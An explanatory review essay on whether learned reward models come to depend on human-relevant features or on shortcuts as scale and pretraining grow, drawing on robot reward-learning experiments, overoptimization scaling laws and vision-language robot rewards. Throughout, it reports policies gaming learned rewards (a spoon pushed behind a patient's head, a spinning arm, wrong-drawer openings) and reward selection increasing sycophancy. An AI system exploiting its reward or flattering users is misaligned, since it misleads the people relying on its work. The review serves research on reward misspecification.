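# Experiments to Test Whether Learned Rewards Come to Depend on the Features Humans Care About

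## The dispute and what would count as settling it

Reward learning is a way to train an AI system towards a goal that nobody can write down as a formula. People compare examples of behaviour, and engineers use those comparisons to fit a reward model, which scores any new behaviour. A policy is the system whose behaviour they train or select to score highly. Roboticists use reward learning to teach machines how people want a task done, and chatbot developers use it to shape how their language models answer.

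A reward model can agree with people's judgments for the wrong reasons. Suppose people prefer correct answers, and the correct answers in the data also happen to be longer. A reward model that scored length alone would match most of their choices. Correctness is a human-relevant feature, a property that people would, on reflection, count as a reason for their judgment. Length is a shortcut because it predicts the labels without being a reason for them. Researchers disagree about whether this problem fades as reward models grow larger and start from better pretraining, the first phase of training, in which a network learns from large amounts of text or images before training on preference data.

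### From comparisons to a score

The raw material is the preference pair: two behaviours, A and B, with a label for the one that a person judged better. Most work turns such labels into scores with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) for the score of A. The probability that a person prefers A to B is then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

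The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Training adjusts r to make the labels people gave as probable as possible. For a robot, A and B are whole trajectories, and *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) scores a trajectory by adding up the scores of its steps. For a language model, A and B are two answers to one prompt. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out that adding any constant to all the scores for a given prompt leaves every probability unchanged, so raw scores for different prompts are not comparable.

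The formula leaves open what r looks like inside. In the older approach a designer lists features in advance, and training only finds their weights:

r = w₁ × feature₁ + w₂ × feature₂ + …

Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, give the example of a robot arm carrying a cup near a laptop. The person wants the cup kept away from the laptop because liquid might spill. If the designer's list of features includes horizontal distance from the laptop, the robot needs very little human input to learn to give it a large weight. If the list omits that feature, no choice of weights can express what the person wants. They argue that for most real tasks, nobody can list everything that might matter beforehand.

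An end-to-end reward model replaces the list of hand-chosen features with a neural network that takes in the raw input, outputs a score, and learns the features and their weights together. For language, engineers usually start from a pretrained model (the base model) and replace its last layer, which predicts the next word, with one that produces a single number. In *reward-lens*, a software library for inspecting such models, Nadaf (2026) writes this number as r = w·h + b, where h is the list of numbers the network has computed by the end of the answer, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. This is the same linear formula as before, but the features in h are learned.

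### The cup and the laptop

A single demonstration of the cup going around the laptop has several possible explanations. Bobu and colleagues note that the person may have just happened to keep the cup upright, or may like curved paths in general.

An invented example shows how such a confusion survives training. Let d be the path's distance from the laptop and c its curvature. Suppose the laptop is in the middle of the table in every training example, so a path can keep clear of it only by curving. If d and c are scaled so that they are equal in all these examples, the reward r = w₁d + w₂c gives the same scores with weights (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1). All three fit the labels equally well, and more data of the same kind will not distinguish them.

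Now somebody moves the laptop to the edge. A straight path keeps clear of it (d = 2, c = 0), while a sweeping path passes over it (d = 0, c = 3). With weights (1, 0), the straight path scores higher, 2 to 0. With weights (0.5, 0.5), the sweeping path scores higher, 1.5 to 1, and the cup goes over the laptop. The weight w₂ is the reward's reliance on curvature, meaning how much the score changes when only curvature changes.

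Whether a feature matters to a person can also depend on other features. In one test task from *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026), the robot must avoid the laptop when carrying an open cup but can take any path when the cup is closed. A reward that depended only on distance to the laptop would be wrong in one of the two cases, even though the person cares about distance. The reward must also combine the features the way the person does. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) formalizes this by writing a trajectory's value as a sum over the person's own features, with each feature's strength multiplied by how much the person likes it, and studies when feedback is enough to recover that sum.

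### The case for convergence

The convergence claim is that scale and pretraining drive a learned reward's reliance on shortcuts towards zero, so that it depends on the features humans care about instead. The argument is that a network that predicts human writing well has had to learn a good deal about laptops, liquids and what happens when one spills on the other. Preference training then needs only a few labels to pick out a concept the network already has. A network trained from scratch has to build the concept from the labels, and it may well build something cruder.

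Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, give a reason to expect the same concepts in every large model. They hypothesise that networks with different data and training objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They suggest this happens because few internal representations can serve many tasks at once, larger networks are better able to find the good ones, and deep networks lean towards simple solutions. To measure how similar two models are, they find an item's nearest neighbours inside each model and count the overlap. Among 78 vision models, those that solved more tasks were more alike, and language models that predicted text better were also more like vision models. In one case that compares models with people directly, the distances between colours inside language models resemble the distances that humans perceive, and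 earlier work they cite found that the resemblance grew with model size.

Less of this carries over to rewards than it first appears. Convergence among models helps only if they converge on concepts close to people's, and only if preference training then makes the reward depend on the right one. A network that represents the world well will also represent the length of an answer well. Huh and colleagues expect scale to make a model's biases reflect those of its data more accurately, which is different from removing them. If the people who labelled the pairs were biased toward long answers, a larger reward model might learn that bias better.

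The measured convergence is also modest. The overlap between language and vision models reached 0.16 out of a maximum of 1, and Huh and colleagues had not seen the same trend in robotics. They acknowledge that systems built for a special purpose may do well by using shortcuts. This could apply to a reward model, which has a rather special purpose even though it starts from a general network.

Later work has narrowed the hypothesis further. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that wider and deeper networks get higher similarity scores by chance alone. They estimated the chance level by shuffling which item in one model corresponds to which item in the other. After the correction, most of the convergence on overall similarity measures disappeared, but agreement about which items are neighbours remained. You, Jang and colleagues (2026) replied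 in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that the agreement extends beyond local neighbourhoods. They linked all the items in a model by the shortest possible network of connections and found that these networks also grow more alike as models become more capable. Agreement on exact distances was much weaker.

Large models increasingly agree about which things are similar. This supports the premise that the concepts are present, but it is weaker evidence about rewards, because w·h depends on how far apart two answers lie, and the models agree poorly about distances.

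### The case for persistence

The persistence claim is that models will still rely on shortcuts enough to matter, however large they are and however much pretraining they get. The best argument for it, as in the cup example, is that the labels lack the necessary information, so a bigger network cannot extract it from them.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out exactly how much preferences leave open about a reward, which is less than the slogan "many rewards fit" suggests. If people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, unlimited comparisons of all possible fragments of behaviour, down to single steps, fix the reward for every step that can occur. Noise in the choices helps, because how often people choose the worse option reveals how close the two are in value. The reward is no longer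 fully determined when the data are finite, when they skip some kinds of case, or when the environment changes so that previously impossible steps become possible. Real preference data are always finite and always skip some kinds of case.

Eisenstein and colleagues showed that where the labels leave a choice open, the random seed used in pretraining can settle it. They pretrained a language model from scratch five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the seed between runs. For each task, they then trained five reward models from each pretrained model, giving 25 per task and size. The 25 had similar accuracy on ordinary test data, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. But when two reward models with different pretraining seeds scored the same 16 answers, they gave their highest scores to different answers more than half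 the time, on both summarisation and helpfulness and at every size.

Disagreement doesn't show reliance on a shortcut, because some of the 16 answers may have been about equally good. Three billion parameters is also small for a language model today, so the flat trend up to that size is weak evidence about larger models.

A defender of convergence can accept all of this. Something must fill the gap that the labels leave, and the defender hopes that good pretraining will fill it with the features people would have chosen. The dispute is mainly about whether that hope is justified. Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2023) reject it for robots. In *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, they write that it is "unreasonable to assume" that human and robot representations will align naturally in real-world settings. They want a representation that captures everything relevant to the task and nothing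 irrelevant, that people can teach with little effort, and that people can inspect. They conclude that researchers must work on this alignment explicitly, in addition to the task itself.

One way of doing so is the feature trace used in the cup study. The person places the robot's arm directly above the laptop and moves it away, and the robot treats each state along the path as less "near the laptop" than the one before. A trace of 20 states yields 190 ordered comparisons about that feature. On a real arm, rewards built from features learned this way generalised better than an end-to-end reward. The results were less clear when novices taught the features in simulation.

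This evidence comes from robotics, where data are scarce. Bobu, Peng and colleagues acknowledge this and contrast the field with language and vision, where very large datasets have brought success across many tasks. Their argument is therefore strong for a robot that learns from a few dozen demonstrations and much weaker for a reward model built on a large language model. Direct teaching also carries a risk, because structure that people build in by hand is "useful only if correct" (*Getting aligned on representational alignment*, 2023). *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (2024) describes a method between the two, which uses preference comparisons to reshape a robot's visual representation so that nobody has to name the features.

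### Decodable, used, and robust to optimisation

Part of the dispute comes from treating different questions as one. Take distance from the laptop again.

- **Is it decodable?** Can someone read the distance off the network's internal activity? The usual test is a probe, a small model that predicts the feature from h.
- **Does the reward use it?** Does the score change when the distance changes and the rest stays the same? Only an intervention can show this, either on the input or inside the network.
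- **Does the reward still track it after optimisation?** A policy trained against the reward will seek out unusual behaviours with high scores. These make up the policy-induced distribution, and the score may follow the distance on ordinary paths and lose it there.

Much of the theory on both sides concerns only the first of these, decodability. Huh and colleagues compare representations. Bobu, Peng and colleagues define alignment by how well a linear map can recover the person's features from the robot's, with a penalty for the size of the robot's representation, which also measures decodability. But the two claims are about whether the learned reward uses the features, and their practical importance depends on what happens when that reward is optimised.

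Information can be decodable from a model even when the model's output makes little or no use of it. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), one experiment used pictures of digits whose colour went along with the correct label during training. The classifier came to depend on colour so heavily that it got 0% right on the worst group of test pictures, yet the researchers could still decode the digit from it with close to the best possible accuracy. *BiasReducer* (2026) describes a method that deliberately produces the same separation in a reward model. The method changes only w, so that the score no longer correlates linearly with an unwanted attribute. Because h is unchanged, the attribute is as decodable as before.

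A failed probe is also inconclusive. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites an experiment that covered 72 combinations of task and model. In 5 of them, researchers could steer the model's output with an internal vector even though three different decoders had failed to read the answer.

Papadatos and Freedman (2024) study both decoding and optimisation in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*. They trained a probe to detect sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, inside UltraRM, a reward model with 13 billion parameters. The probe also worked on questions outside its training data. They then asked a language model for feedback on 300 poems, telling it in some prompts that the user liked or disliked the poem, and kept whichever of up to 32 answers UltraRM scored highest. The more answers they chose from, the more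 the feedback matched the user's opinion. When they subtracted a multiple of the probe's output from the score, choosing from more answers made the feedback less sycophantic. UltraRM therefore contained the information needed to penalise sycophancy, but selecting answers by its score alone increased it. The experiment does not show whether the sycophantic answers scored highly because they agreed with the user or because of something correlated with agreement, such as a warm tone.

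### What makes a result decisive

A result is decisive if it is much likelier under one claim than under the other. Bayes' rule puts this in numbers: the odds on convergence after a result equal the odds before it, multiplied by

P(result if convergence is true) / P(result if persistence is true)

Suppose a reader gives convergence and persistence even odds, then learns that a large reward model has scored above 90% on held-out preference pairs. Such a score is very likely if convergence is true, with a probability of, say, 0.95. It is also likely if persistence is true, say 0.90, because a shortcut that predicts the training labels will predict test labels from the same source. The likelihood ratio is 1.06, so the reader's confidence in convergence rises from 50% to 51%. Five such results would raise it only to 57%, even if they were fully independent. If the test pairs instead reversed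 the link between shortcut and quality, and the probability of passing were 0.80 under convergence and 0.08 under persistence, one pass would raise the reader's confidence from 50% to 91%.

The probabilities are invented, but the reason for the small ratio is real. Tien and colleagues trained a reward for a robot that feeds a patient. The learned reward reached 97.6% accuracy on test pairs, but the policy trained on it succeeded 60% of the time, against 99% for one trained on the true reward. That failure is hardly decisive evidence against convergence through scale and pretraining, because nobody who believes in such convergence expects it in a small network trained from scratch.

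Both claims must be made more precise before any result can count against them. "Large enough to matter" needs a threshold fixed in advance, such as reliance on the shortcut that changes the winner in one pair out of twenty. "Towards zero" needs a model size by which reliance should have fallen below that threshold. Otherwise one side can always ask for a bigger model, and the other can always say a smaller effect still matters. The shortcut must also be defined carefully. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) points out that some of the correlation between length and reward reflects real information in the longer answers. Length is therefore a shortcut only to the extent that it still predicts reward after accounting for content.

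With that in place, the claims lead to different expectations:

| Test | If convergence is true | If persistence is true |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution shift that breaks the link between shortcut and quality | The loss of accuracy shrinks towards zero as models and pretraining improve | A material loss remains in the largest models, above all on cases that a policy has sought out |
| Scaling curve of reliance on the shortcut | It falls below the threshold and keeps falling | It levels off above the threshold, or rises |
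| Shortcut planted in the training labels | Larger models resist ever stronger shortcuts, given some pairs that contradict them | Larger models adopt the shortcut about as readily as small ones |
| Internal checks | Removing the shortcut's internal trace barely moves the score | Removing it moves the score at every size, even where the human-relevant feature is decodable |

A downward scaling curve may not show whether reliance will fall to zero or level off above it. Suppose that reliance measures 0.40, 0.30 and 0.24 at three sizes, each ten times the last. A curve that falls to zero fits these points exactly (1.2 divided by 3, by 4 and by 5). So does a curve that levels off at 0.15, with the excess over that floor shrinking by two fifths at each step. At the next tenfold increase, the first curve gives 0.200 and the second 0.204, and few experiments could detect the difference. A downward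 slope is therefore weak evidence for convergence unless reliance falls below the floor that a defender of persistence has named.

An advantage of planted shortcuts is that the experimenter knows their strength, which greatly affects what a result shows. If the shortcut agrees with the label in every pair, as curvature did with the cup, the labels give the model no reason to prefer the human feature, and the outcome depends entirely on pretraining. A large model that still ignored the shortcut would be striking evidence for convergence, but one that adopted it would only confirm that a model can't learn which feature to use from labels that don't distinguish them. If some pairs contradict the shortcut, its adoption by the largest models is much stronger evidence for persistence.

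Internal checks can separate the claims only if they alter the model's internals and measure the effect. Either view predicts that a probe will find the human-relevant feature in a large reward model. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes amnesic probing, in which researchers delete a model's information about a property and measure how its behaviour changes. *SteerRM* (2026) applies a similar idea to reward models. It switches off internal features linked to Markdown formatting, without changing the model's weights, and the bias towards formatted answers shrinks. This shows that the models tested use those features. To bear on the dispute, researchers would have to repeat the same deletion across a range of model sizes and vary the amount of pretraining separately.

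## Three robot tasks and a stand-in judge: tests where the true reward is known

In a simulation, an experimenter can write down the true reward and use it to label preference pairs without showing it to the learner. The experimenter can then use the true reward to measure how well a policy trained on the learned reward performs. Tien and colleagues ran this experiment on three robot tasks. In Reacher, an arm with two joints must bring its tip to a target, and the true reward at each step is minus the sum of the distance to the target and the squared size of the motor commands. In Feeding, a robot brings food on a spoon to a patient's mouth. In Itch Scratching, it scratches a spot on a person's arm.

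They trained an expert policy on the true reward, then replaced a share of its actions with random ones, from none to all, to get good and bad behaviour to compare. They paired each of 324 trajectories with every other, giving 52,326 pairs, and labelled each pair by the true reward. A small neural network, with hidden layers of 128 and 64 units, learned a reward from these labels. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a policy raises its score by trial and error, to train one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward, for a million steps each.

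| Task | Accuracy on test pairs | Success, policy trained on learned reward | Success, policy trained on true reward | Learned reward's score for the first policy | Learned reward's score for the second policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 0.966 | 0.100 | 0.827 | 45.0 | 3.4 |
| Feeding | 0.976 | 0.603 | 0.990 | 277.2 | 124.0 |
| Itch Scratching | 0.928 | 0.013 | 0.970 | 16.6 | 10.3 |

The learned rewards ranked at least 93% of unseen pairs correctly, yet two of the three policies trained on them almost never did the task. (Theorists have since proved that low error on a fixed test set cannot rule this out.)

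A policy can also fail because the optimiser got stuck, even when the reward is sound. The last two columns show whether this happened. If the optimiser alone had caused the failure, the successful policy would have scored higher under the learned reward. The failing policy scored higher on all three tasks, so a better optimiser would only have found behaviour with a still higher learned score. The result was the opposite for a running robot called HalfCheetah. With all the data, the policy trained on the true reward scored 816 under the learned reward, while the policy trained on the learned reward scored 191. The learned reward was roughly right in that case, and the optimiser had failed. Tien and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of the task, whose true reward depends on little more than forward speed.

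More data helped in Feeding, where success rose from 6% with 780 pairs to 44% with 7,140 and 60% with 52,326. In Itch Scratching, success never passed 1.3%. The largest dataset is less varied than its size suggests, because all 52,326 pairs come from the same 324 trajectories.

### The spoon behind the head and the spinning arm

In Feeding, let y be the spoon's position along a line through the patient's head, negative in front of the mouth, zero at the mouth and positive behind it. The true reward contains the term −|y|, which is highest at the mouth. In most training trajectories the spoon approaches from the front, where −|y| equals y, so a reward that increases with y fits them just as well. But at y = 0.2, behind the mouth, the true term is −0.2 and the learned one is +0.2, so the policy pushed the spoon towards the back of the patient's head.

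In Reacher, the arm folded up and spun. High-reward states in the training data had slightly faster joints, and the network gave joint speed a small positive weight. To illustrate with invented numbers, a weight of 0.05 on a speed that ranges from −5 to 5 in the training data changes the score by at most half a point, too little to reorder most pairs. If the policy spins the joint at a speed of 200, the same weight adds ten points. The network had correctly scored a folded arm below one that reached the target, but the speed bonus outweighed that difference once the folded arm was spinning.

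The threshold in the persistence claim therefore has to apply to the policy-induced distribution as well as to ordinary pairs. Reacher's reward got 3.4% of test pairs wrong, for all reasons combined, so it would have met even a limit of one wrong winner in twenty.

### Why a distance between rewards depends on where one measures it

Training a policy for every candidate reward is expensive, and researchers have looked for ways to compare rewards directly. EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which Adam Gleave and colleagues introduced in 2020, first removes differences between two rewards that cannot affect which policy is best. It then computes the correlation ρ between them over a chosen set of cases, and defines their distance as

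distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

Two rewards that always agree up to scale have distance 0, unrelated rewards have distance 0.707, and exact opposites have distance 1.

Tien and colleagues used EPIC to compare their network, which has layers of 128 and 64 units, with a larger one that has three layers of 256. On the cases used for reward learning, the larger network was closer to the true reward, with a distance of 0.210 compared with 0.233 for the smaller one. These distances correspond to correlations with the true reward of about 0.91 and 0.89. On the cases that arose during policy training, the larger network was further away, at 0.707 compared with 0.598, which correspond to correlations of zero and 0.28.

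Noisy labels produced the same reversal in Feeding. On the reward-learning cases, a reward learned from a simulated user who sometimes chose the worse option was closer to the true reward than one learned from perfect labels (EPIC distance 0.136 against 0.165). On the policy's cases, it was further away (0.164 against 0.130). EPIC distance was not always misleading, since it was large on both sets of cases when the learner could not observe some of the features that the true reward depended on.

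Policy results followed a similar pattern as the reward network grew. The policy improved steadily only in Feeding with the full data. In Reacher, it first improved and then did worse than with the smallest network, and with 780 pairs, bigger networks led to worse policies. This is mild evidence that capacity without pretraining is not enough.

### Taking inputs away and putting one in

If shortcuts cause the failures, deleting them from the input should help. Reacher's reward network receives 13 numbers, eight of which, such as the joint speeds and the target's coordinates, are not used to compute the true reward. Performance improved almost in proportion to the number of these distractors that Tien and colleagues removed. Removing distractors had no clear benefit in Feeding, because the harmful input there was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which had to stay because it is needed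 to compute the true reward.

Itch Scratching failed for a further reason. In a proper scratch, the tool touches the target more than a minimum distance from its last contact point and presses no harder than a set force. The network received all the numbers needed to work this out, but it did not learn the motion even with more data, greater capacity, perfect labels and no distractors. Performance rose sharply when the researchers added one input, "scratched", which recorded whether a proper scratch had just happened. They suspect that the network had learned simple correlations involving a few variables instead of the rule that combines many.

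Both sides can use this result. The learned reward failed even though its input contained the relevant information, which supports persistence for networks of this kind. But a single ready-made concept largely repaired the failure, and defenders of convergence expect pretraining to supply such concepts.

Two other remedies did not work. A penalty on behaviour unlike the training data made the results worse, because the policy learned to exploit the penalty too. Tien and colleagues also tried collecting new labels as the policy changed. In each of 50 rounds, they drew ten trajectories from the latest policy, labelled the pairs and continued training both reward and policy. The reward still reached low test error, and the policy still performed badly. They call this test preliminary, but the result is surprising enough to justify a larger one, because the new pairs should have revealed the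 reward's mistakes.

Chance also affects which features a learned reward depends on. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built six small grid worlds with known rewards. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when it moves. Successful agents walk to the goal and stop, so still water accompanies success, but an agent can earn a reward for still water by standing anywhere. In one of these tasks, where the agent must cross a row of lava, standard preference learning earned an average return of 8.7 over five seeds, with a standard deviation of 12.8. The results varied so much because some runs learned to reward reaching the goal and others learned to reward still water.

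In the other three grid worlds, the goal's position or the key's colour followed the shortcut in 90% of training layouts, and the other 10% could contradict it. Chen and colleagues tried to use the data better by choosing the comparisons most informative about the reward network's weights. Their method doubled the average return in one task, changed it little in another, and failed in the third, as did every other method. With five runs per task, they describe the statistical evidence for their method's advantage as not particularly strong.

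All these experiments used small networks without pretraining. Reacher's 13 numbers are not labeled as speeds or distances, so even a person who understood arms and targets could not tell from the list alone which should matter. The results therefore cannot show how often a model that starts with some knowledge of spoons and mouths would learn a bad reward despite high test accuracy.

### A language model in place of the human judge

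Earlier work did use pretrained reward models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how far one can optimise against a learned reward before the true reward suffers. Asking people to judge every stage of training would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, originally trained on human preferences, as a stand-in judge. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels and kept the rest for testing. All these models, including the judge, used the architecture of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020.

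They then optimised a policy against each learner and recorded the judge's score as the true reward. They did this with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one the learner scores highest. They measured how far a policy had moved from its starting point with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and called its square root d. For best-of-n the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing from 1,000 answers gives d ≈ 2.4.

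The judge's score R first rose and then fell, along two different curves:

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

α controls the early gain and β the later loss. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), at a height of α²/(4β). The other curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), at a height of β times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000 well. That is good evidence that the rise and fall is regular.

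Larger reward models did better. In reinforcement learning, α stayed about the same at every size while β declined smoothly, so the peak came later and higher. In the best-of-n formula, halving β with α unchanged would double both the distance to the peak and its height. More labels also helped, though below about 2,000 pairs every reward model stayed near chance. A larger policy did not exploit the reward more. Gao and colleagues attribute β mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. Their example is that longer answers may be better within that data but stop being better beyond it. On this reading, reward models a thousand times larger are more robust to the kind of shift that made the learned reward fail in Reacher.

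The trouble for the present dispute lies in the judge. Suppose its score is

G = H + sL

where H is what people would value on reflection, L is the length of the answer and s is the judge's own weight on length. A learner that imitates the judge perfectly also has weight s on length. As learners grow and come closer to G, the measured gap shrinks to nothing, while reliance on length approaches s, which need not be zero. If s is positive, the judge's score can even keep rising while answers become too long for human readers. The experiment measures convergence on the judge, and would give the same encouraging curves whether or not the judge had the right values.

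The worry is realistic because the judge and learners shared an architecture, the largest learner was half the judge's size, and a bias that both picked up from similar pretraining would be invisible. Gao and colleagues mention that in other experiments in the same setting, optimised policies wrote very long answers when short ones would have been better. They list correlation between reward models as a reason their results might not transfer, and say their experiment does not cover the mismatch between labels and human intent. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that the judge is usually much larger than the learners to reflect the fact that human preferences are too complex for a finite network to capture. A larger judge is harder to copy, but it can still share the learners' mistakes.

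In the robot tasks, by contrast, the true reward was a formula developed independently of the learner. A test of convergence needs both that independence and a well-pretrained reward model.

### Pretrained rewards in new robot scenes

Recent robotics work comes close to this combination. Its reward models start from vision-language models, which are pretrained on images and text. They take a video of a robot and a written instruction, and score the robot's progress or success. Simulators, or people watching the robot, supply the true outcome. Pretraining has narrowed the gap that Tien and colleagues found, especially when combined with further training on robot failures, but has not closed it.

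The most favourable results come from Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*. They trained reward models of 4 and 8 billion parameters on about 45,000 scored robot episodes. Most available robot videos show successes, so they created examples of failure by pairing videos with instructions the robot did not fulfil and by cutting videos short. They then compared three sources of reward for improving a real robot's policy on two tasks absent from the reward model's training.

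| Reward used to improve the policy | Toy monkey moved onto towel | Drawer opened |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a general model for robotics | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Human labels | 75% | 90% |

RoboReward gave 64% of the improvement that human labels gave on the first task and 88% on the second. Each figure comes from 20 trials, so the differences between RoboReward and human labels (10 successes against 15 on the first task, and 16 against 18 on the second) could be due to chance. The model's average error on a five-point scale was 0.67, but it reached 1.39 on videos from one two-armed robot.

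In simulation, Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between reward accuracy on held-out episodes and the success of the resulting policy. This is compatible with Tien and colleagues' finding that rewards with 99.5% validation accuracy produced worse policies than rewards with 98.5%, because accuracy can separate poor rewards from decent ones and still fail to rank the best ones correctly. Lee and colleagues compared an untrained reward model with several stages of its training, a range wide enough to include poor models. Their optimiser also steered a policy already trained on demonstrations, which makes bizarre behaviour less likely than learning from scratch does. *Revisiting the Learning Objectives of Vision-Language Reward Models* (2025) likewise treats a reward's agreement with the true reward on pairs of moments as separate from its ability to guide a robot to its goal.

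Learning from scratch is a harsher test. In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained policies on 40 tasks, starting from random actions and using only a learned reward. Policies reached 50% success on 7 tasks with GPT-5 as the reward, and on 5 with Gemini. Policies trained with specialised reward models, including RoboReward, achieved almost nothing outside one family of simulated tasks. With SOLE-R1, an 8-billion-parameter model the team trained for this purpose, policies reached 50% success on 24 tasks.

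They also compared each reward model's estimate of progress with the policies' actual progress. The general models failed mainly through reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score without doing the task. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a clear example from a simulated nut-fitting task, in which the score from a vision-language model climbed throughout training but the policy never succeeded. SOLE-R1's failures more often came from scores too flat or noisy to learn from. GPT-5 and the Gemini models tested are no longer the strongest general models, and their successors may do better.

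Two variations on SOLE-R1 help explain its advantage. Reward hacking increased when Schroeder and colleagues left out general training on space and time that was unrelated to robot progress. This directly supports one part of the convergence argument, that broad knowledge makes a reward harder to fool. Hacking also increased substantially when they trained the model on expert behaviour alone, because situations that merely looked close to the goal received high scores. This suggests that broad knowledge is not enough without examples of failure.

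### The wrong drawer

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest modern counterpart to the three robot tasks. It trained policies against two pretrained reward models, RoboReward 8B and Robometer, and read the outcomes from the simulator. Robometer (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) was built from a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model and trained on over a million trajectories, many of them failures. In six unfamiliar scenes, it was 32% better than earlier models at distinguishing successes from flawed attempts. Its training also included videos paired with the wrong instruction, with progress set to zero, so that the score would depend on the instruction.

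In the main task, the instruction is to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The starting policy succeeded in 17% of attempts. In another 14% it failed but pulled the upper drawer further open, which counts as a wrong-drawer failure. Training on Robometer's score raised successes by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. Training on the true outcome raised successes by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.6, a change within the margin of error. Training on RoboReward's score had much the same effect as training on Robometer's. The effect also appeared on a real robot, where wrong-drawer failures rose from 8% of trials to 24% after training on Robometer and to 10% after training on the true outcome.

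The usual check had given no warning. A common measure of a reward model is the probability that it scores a random success above a random failure, and Robometer's was 0.850. Against wrong-drawer failures alone it was 0.539, barely better than a coin toss. Those cases made up about 17% of the failures, and on the rest Robometer scored about 0.914, so the average looked good:

0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 ≈ 0.850

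Luo and colleagues explain the outcome with a rule about weak optimisation. As training begins to favour high scores, the logarithm of an outcome's frequency grows at a rate equal to

mean score of that outcome − mean score of all the policy's behaviour

The average reward over all attempts was 0.32. Successes averaged 0.64 and wrong-drawer failures 0.61. Both were well above the overall average, so they became more common, while attempts that achieved nothing became less common. Wrong-drawer failures could increase even though the reward ranked them slightly below successes.

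They tested the rule on a second task, stacking a bright red cube on a block when a similar cube was nearby. For each of three arrangements, they predicted in advance whether training on Robometer would increase stacks of the wrong cube. All three predictions were right. In the arrangement where they predicted an increase, wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69%, while training on the true reward eliminated them. In the other two, training on Robometer also eliminated wrong stacks, and success reached 88% and 84%.

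These tests also show what the score depended on. When Luo and colleagues changed the drawer instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to videos in which the middle drawer opened. In the stacking task, when the decoy was nearly the same red, it scored cubes from one position higher, whichever cube was there. When the decoy was blue, the score depended more on which cube it was. So Robometer used position as a shortcut mainly when the relevant feature was hard to see, and a model with better vision might rely on it less.

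An intervention confirmed that Robometer had been rewarding the movement of objects that the instruction did not mention. After each attempt, the researchers returned every object not named in the instruction to its starting place in the simulator, rendered the images again and had Robometer score the new images. Training on these scores no longer increased wrong-object failures in either task, and success in the flagged stacking arrangement rose from 19% to 82%. Rendering the scene again without moving anything back did not help.

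This is stronger evidence that this type of error persists than the original robot tasks provided, because the reward models had extensive pretraining and their makers had tried to prevent it. But the failure is milder, since the policies did get better at the task. Luo and colleagues blame the training data and recommend adding videos in which the robot performs the right action on the wrong object. If that works at a fixed model size, the labels had lacked the necessary information. The study cannot isolate the effect of size, because its two reward models differ in data, training method and number of parameters.

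Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, do compare sizes, on a simpler shortcut: the wording of the instruction. They kept 2,390 robot videos fixed and rephrased the instructions, with checks that the meaning stayed the same. They then counted how often a model judged one video a failure under one wording and a success under another. For rewordings that turned an action into a description of the goal, or the reverse, the results within each model family were:

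| Family | Smaller to larger model | Videos with contradictory verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 8, 32 and 235 billion parameters | 26%, 19%, 26% |
| Gemma 3 | 12 and 27 billion parameters | 21%, 32% |
| Llama 4 | Scout and Maverick | 56%, 36% |

Jeung and colleagues conclude that larger models tend to be less stable, but across the three model families, stability does not consistently rise or fall with size. Training on robot rewards had a clearer effect. RoboReward 8B gave contradictory verdicts on 11% of the videos, compared with 26% for the general Qwen3-VL model of the same size. Part of that advantage may arise because the test videos come from the same collections as RoboReward's training videos, though they show different tasks.

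Wording may also have affected choices. When 11 models each had to pick the best of 20 videos, the models that contradicted themselves more often also picked worse videos, with a correlation of 0.88 between the rate of contradiction and the progress lost. Models that understand the videos poorly may do badly on both measures, so the correlation does not prove that wording caused the loss. No policy trained against these scores, and the robot experiments have not yet varied model size alone to test whether a larger model's reward would hold up better under such training.

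## Why reward-model benchmarks cannot answer the question: the length-penalty experiment

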